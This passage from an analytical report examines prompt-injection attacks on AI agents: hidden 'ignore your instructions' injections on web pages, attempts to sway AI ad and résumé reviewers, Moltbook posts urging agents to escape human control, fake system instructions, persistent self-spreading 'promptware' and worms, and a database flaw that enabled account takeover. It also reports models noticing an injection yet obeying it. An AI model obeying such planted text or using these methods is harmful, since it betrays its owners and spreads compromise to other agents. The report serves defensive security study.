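54 templates account for 95% of these injections. In the most common one, the attacker tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. The search method probably explains part of this uniformity, because searching for known phrases finds copies of known attacks more easily than text written for one victim.

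Site operators planted about four-fifths of the injections in the crawl. Many wanted to disrupt or identify programs that collect their content, or to forbid its reuse. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were meant to extract secrets.

Some attackers target a particular kind of system. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections that promote a job candidate to software that screens applications. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a page with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve a scam advertisement. The team knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed reviewer.

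Attackers who target ad reviewers make that choice before the run, but this is weaker than static corruption because whoever writes a page can't decide which reviewer opens it, or whether any does. These attackers also don't react to anything that happens during a run. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections and found that they rarely worked. The team asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing the injections, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed it in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, while models from closed-source developers followed it in 0.6% of runs across all formats.

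Plain text is riskier because it removes the formatting that shows a model which passages were hidden from human readers. The rates for other formats are lower partly because some runs failed when pages were too long for the model to read. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The test did not include complete agents with tools and safeguards, whose rates could be higher or lower.

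At a success rate of 8%, choosing victims well helps little if the attacker has only one try at each. An attacker who needs three particular agents would compromise all three about once in 2,000 attempts, if the agents respond independently.

Attacks of this kind are becoming more common. Google repeatedly scanned a public web archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no counts, so the increase may be from a small base. Most of the injections looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and few used the advanced techniques that researchers had already published. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. If attackers planted more pages, agents would be more likely to encounter one, but attackers would have no more control over which agents did.

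### Attacks and influence on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. Its agents post, comment and vote in public, so an attacker can see which accounts attract attention. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an agent work continuously on its owner's computer.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied Moltbook's first nine days, when 27,269 agents wrote about 483,000 posts and comments. Their pattern-matching software flagged 15,915 attacks and classified 31.9% of them as social engineering, such as appeals to break free of human control, and only 3.7% as prompt injection. These categories are rough. For example, the paper counts a report of a flaw in Moltbook's voting system, with code to exploit it, as prompt injection.

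Attack posts had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts. Four posts with scores between 586,000 and 731,000 account for more than half of the attack posts' combined score, so the average is a poor guide to how attacks usually fare. The highest score is equivalent to about 27 votes from every agent in the dataset, so someone may have exploited the voting flaw. Attack posts averaged 8.0 comments and other posts 3.8, a smaller difference than in scores.

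Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9% of the responses to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive. The 4.9% figure is not an attack success rate, because an agent can promise to do something without doing it, or obey without replying.

Reputation on Moltbook is very unequal. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and measured how karma, the site's reputation points, was distributed. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one agent has everything, was 0.935. It would be the same if 6.5% of agents shared all the karma equally and the rest had none. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, cite several studies that found a few hubs dominating the network, with attention more concentrated than is typical of human communities.

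In the simulations of large populations, an attacker who took over such hubs needed far fewer agents than one who chose agents at random. Moltbook may differ, because its agents hardly converse. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to the discussion under their own posts, and that in 85.6% of conversations none of the replies received a reply. A prominent account could spread a text widely, but there is little sign that it could persuade other agents by arguing with them.

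### Was anyone seen picking influential agents?

The main findings of the Moltbook studies include no attacker who picked agents for their influence. The attackers they describe mostly addressed everyone at once or tried to make their own accounts influential.

In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) classified 228,684 posts and found 3,378 that were clearly malicious. It also found two spam campaigns on 31 January, totalling 7,179 posts and probably run by the same operator, who published almost 5,000 posts in one minute. One campaign used fake system instructions to make agents upvote and follow accounts.

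Opening new accounts may also be easier than hijacking prominent ones. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found only 17,000 owners behind them and almost nothing to stop one person from registering millions. Agreement proofs assume a known set of *n* parties. An attacker who can add five agents to a group of ten honest ones controls a third of the fifteen without corrupting any of the original ten, and a third is already too many for agreement with plain messages.

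One post came closer to selecting victims, with hidden text that asked any agent processing it to reply with a code word and its own name. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a test of which agents automatically follow embedded instructions. The replies would give the post's author a list of easy targets. Attacking those agents next would be adaptive corruption, though the attacker would be choosing them for their weakness, not their influence. Zhang and colleagues don't report any such attack, and the post's author may have been doing security research.

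They also found signs of automated searches for passwords and private configuration files. Someone running such a search reads the agents' conversations on a large scale, but is looking for any secrets they contain and doesn't need to know which agents influence the others.

### What Moltbook's exposed database made possible

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a flaw that would have let an attacker read and change the site's whole database. Within minutes of browsing the site, Wiz's researchers found a key in its public code that gave them this access. The database contained login keys for every agent, along with karma scores, follower counts and 4,060 private conversations.

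Someone with this access could have read a private discussion, looked up which participants had the most followers, and posted in their names. Taking over an account required a single call to the site's software. An agent whose account was taken over would count as corrupted in an agreement proof, even though the intruder did not control the model or the computer behind it. The intruder would therefore have met the main conditions for adaptive corruption of any decision made through Moltbook posts.

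The attacker could also have edited posts after publication, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. Suppose five agents read a post that supports a proposal, and the attacker then rewrites it to oppose the proposal before five others read it. The two halves of the group then have conflicting messages from the same author, as if the author were one of the traitorous generals. Protocols that assume atomic sending would not be safe on a platform with this flaw.

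Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The site secured the login keys at 23:29, blocked changes to posts at 00:44 and closed the last gaps at 01:00. Wiz reports no abuse, but another researcher had found the same flaw independently, so others could have too. It is unclear how long the flaw had been open before Wiz reported it.

In the nine days that Zhang and colleagues studied, no more than 10,037 agents were active in any 24 hours, and not all of them would have read the same post or obeyed an instruction inserted into it. Fortune's (2026) warning that potentially millions of agents might act on such an instruction therefore seems to overstate the number.

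### Instructions that the attacker can change later

An attacker who has compromised an agent once may be able to keep control of it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls prompts that work like malware "promptware". Such a prompt first has to persist, for example in the agent's long-term memory or in a document the agent keeps retrieving. If the agent can also fetch material from the internet, the stored prompt can direct it to new instructions there. The attacker can then change the agent's behaviour without another injection.

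Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Only two included remote control of this kind. Many of the 36 were demonstrations by researchers, so the review shows that these attacks are possible but not how often criminals use them.

Remote control lets an attacker wait for a discussion to unfold before deciding what its victims should say. It doesn't by itself make the choice of victims adaptive, because every agent that carries the stored instructions already counts as corrupted. An attacker who stores the instructions in all ten agents of a group and later activates the three that matter most has controlled all ten from the start, even though the attack looks adaptive, and no agreement proof covers that case.

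*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a text that makes an OpenClaw agent store it permanently and pass it on to other agents it meets. The laboratory tests used an isolated network and covered five models, three ways of delivering the text and three kinds of harmful instruction, one of which gave the attacker remote control by letting them change the agent's instructions later. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, and one initial message spread through up to five further steps.

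The procedure allows repeated attempts and follow-up messages, so 63% isn't the success rate of a single message. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which restricts what an agent can do on its computer, stopped the attack completely. But the public configurations the study examined had not enabled the controls that would break the cycle.

The worm infects whichever agents its current victims encounter, whether or not they are influential. A well-connected agent is more likely to catch it early and pass it on to many others, so an attacker could reach the hubs of a network without knowing which agents they are.

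By default, OpenClaw agents on Moltbook fetch the same instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the platform's instructions in 40 days of normal operation. New rate limits and content filters changed the agents' behaviour immediately, and a redesign of the file in March halved the number of daily posts. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. Anyone who took over this file could instruct thousands of agents without choosing among them.

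### When one text makes targeting unnecessary

In the ten-agent vote described earlier, seven agents favour the right answer and three the wrong one. An attacker has to change three of the seven votes to win. Suppose all ten agents read the same planted text, and any agent that follows it votes for the wrong answer. If each agent independently follows the text with probability 63%, the attacker wins 93% of the time. If that probability is 8%, the attacker wins 1.4% of the time.

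An attacker who first reads the discussion and then sends the text only to the majority gets exactly the same results, because the other three agents were going to vote for the wrong answer anyway. Choosing victims helps in this example only if the attacker can't reach every agent, or if attacking more agents makes discovery more likely.

Agents built on the same model may not respond independently. If all ten always respond the same way, the attacker's chance of winning is the chance that the text works. The attacker's chance then rises from 1.4% to 8% for the weak injection, but falls from 93% to 63% for the strong one. The two success rates come from very different tests, so these results only illustrate how reach and reliability interact.

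### How fast an attacker would have to be

Agents on Moltbook respond quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that the median time to the first comment on a post was 16 seconds in the first nine days, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that it was 55 seconds over 40 days.

These figures measure how soon the fastest of thousands of agents responds, whereas an adaptive attacker has to reach a particular one. If 10,000 agents each check Moltbook every 30 minutes at different times, one checks in every 0.18 seconds on average, but a chosen agent takes an average of 15 minutes to see a new post. Many agents may take longer, since activity on the site follows working hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that owners start many agents by hand.

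Whether 15 minutes is too slow depends on how often the agents interact. If they talk to each other only at these check-ins, each agent has half an hour between turns. An attacker who needs one minute to read the discussion and publish an injection would then be in time for a chosen agent's next turn in 29 of 30 cases, provided the agent reads the post.

A group of agents that runs inside one application can be much faster. The quickest model in the Aegean tests took little more than a second per response on easy problems. If every turn takes ten seconds, four rounds with all agents answering at once last 40 seconds, so an attacker who needs a minute is too late. To act in time, the attacker would need software that reads the messages, chooses a victim and writes the injection within seconds, and a way to deliver it to that victim.

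The campaign with almost 5,000 posts in a minute shows that attackers can already publish fast enough. Getting a chosen agent to read the text in time is probably harder. An attacker with stolen login keys avoids this problem by posting in the agent's name, without waiting for the agent to read anything. On Moltbook, this attacker could often meet the speed condition for interfering with a broadcast, since many agents see a post only minutes after it is published.

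### What field data miss

The web scans cover only part of what agents read. They miss sites that show an injection only to AI agents and most pages behind a login, including most social media. Groups of agents inside companies leave no public record, although they may have more valuable tools and information than the agents on Moltbook.

Crude attacks on the public web are also weak evidence of what skilled attackers do elsewhere. In the 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the AI tools helped them reach the devices of the engineers who worked on the company's wallets.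 These attackers spent months trying to reach people with valuable access. They did not choose which agents in a discussion to compromise, but attackers this patient might well do so if a group of agents controlled something equally valuable.

Successful attacks are harder to count than attempts. 10a Labs found malicious posts but did not measure whether any agent obeyed them, and an owner may never notice that an agent has carried out an attacker's task alongside the intended one.

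Intent is even harder to establish. An attacker who compromises a prominent agent may have chosen it for its influence, or the agent may simply have read more posts than others. To tell the difference, investigators would need to know what the attacker had read before approaching each victim and which other agents it could have approached. Public posts don't contain this information, but a platform's access logs and private messages might.
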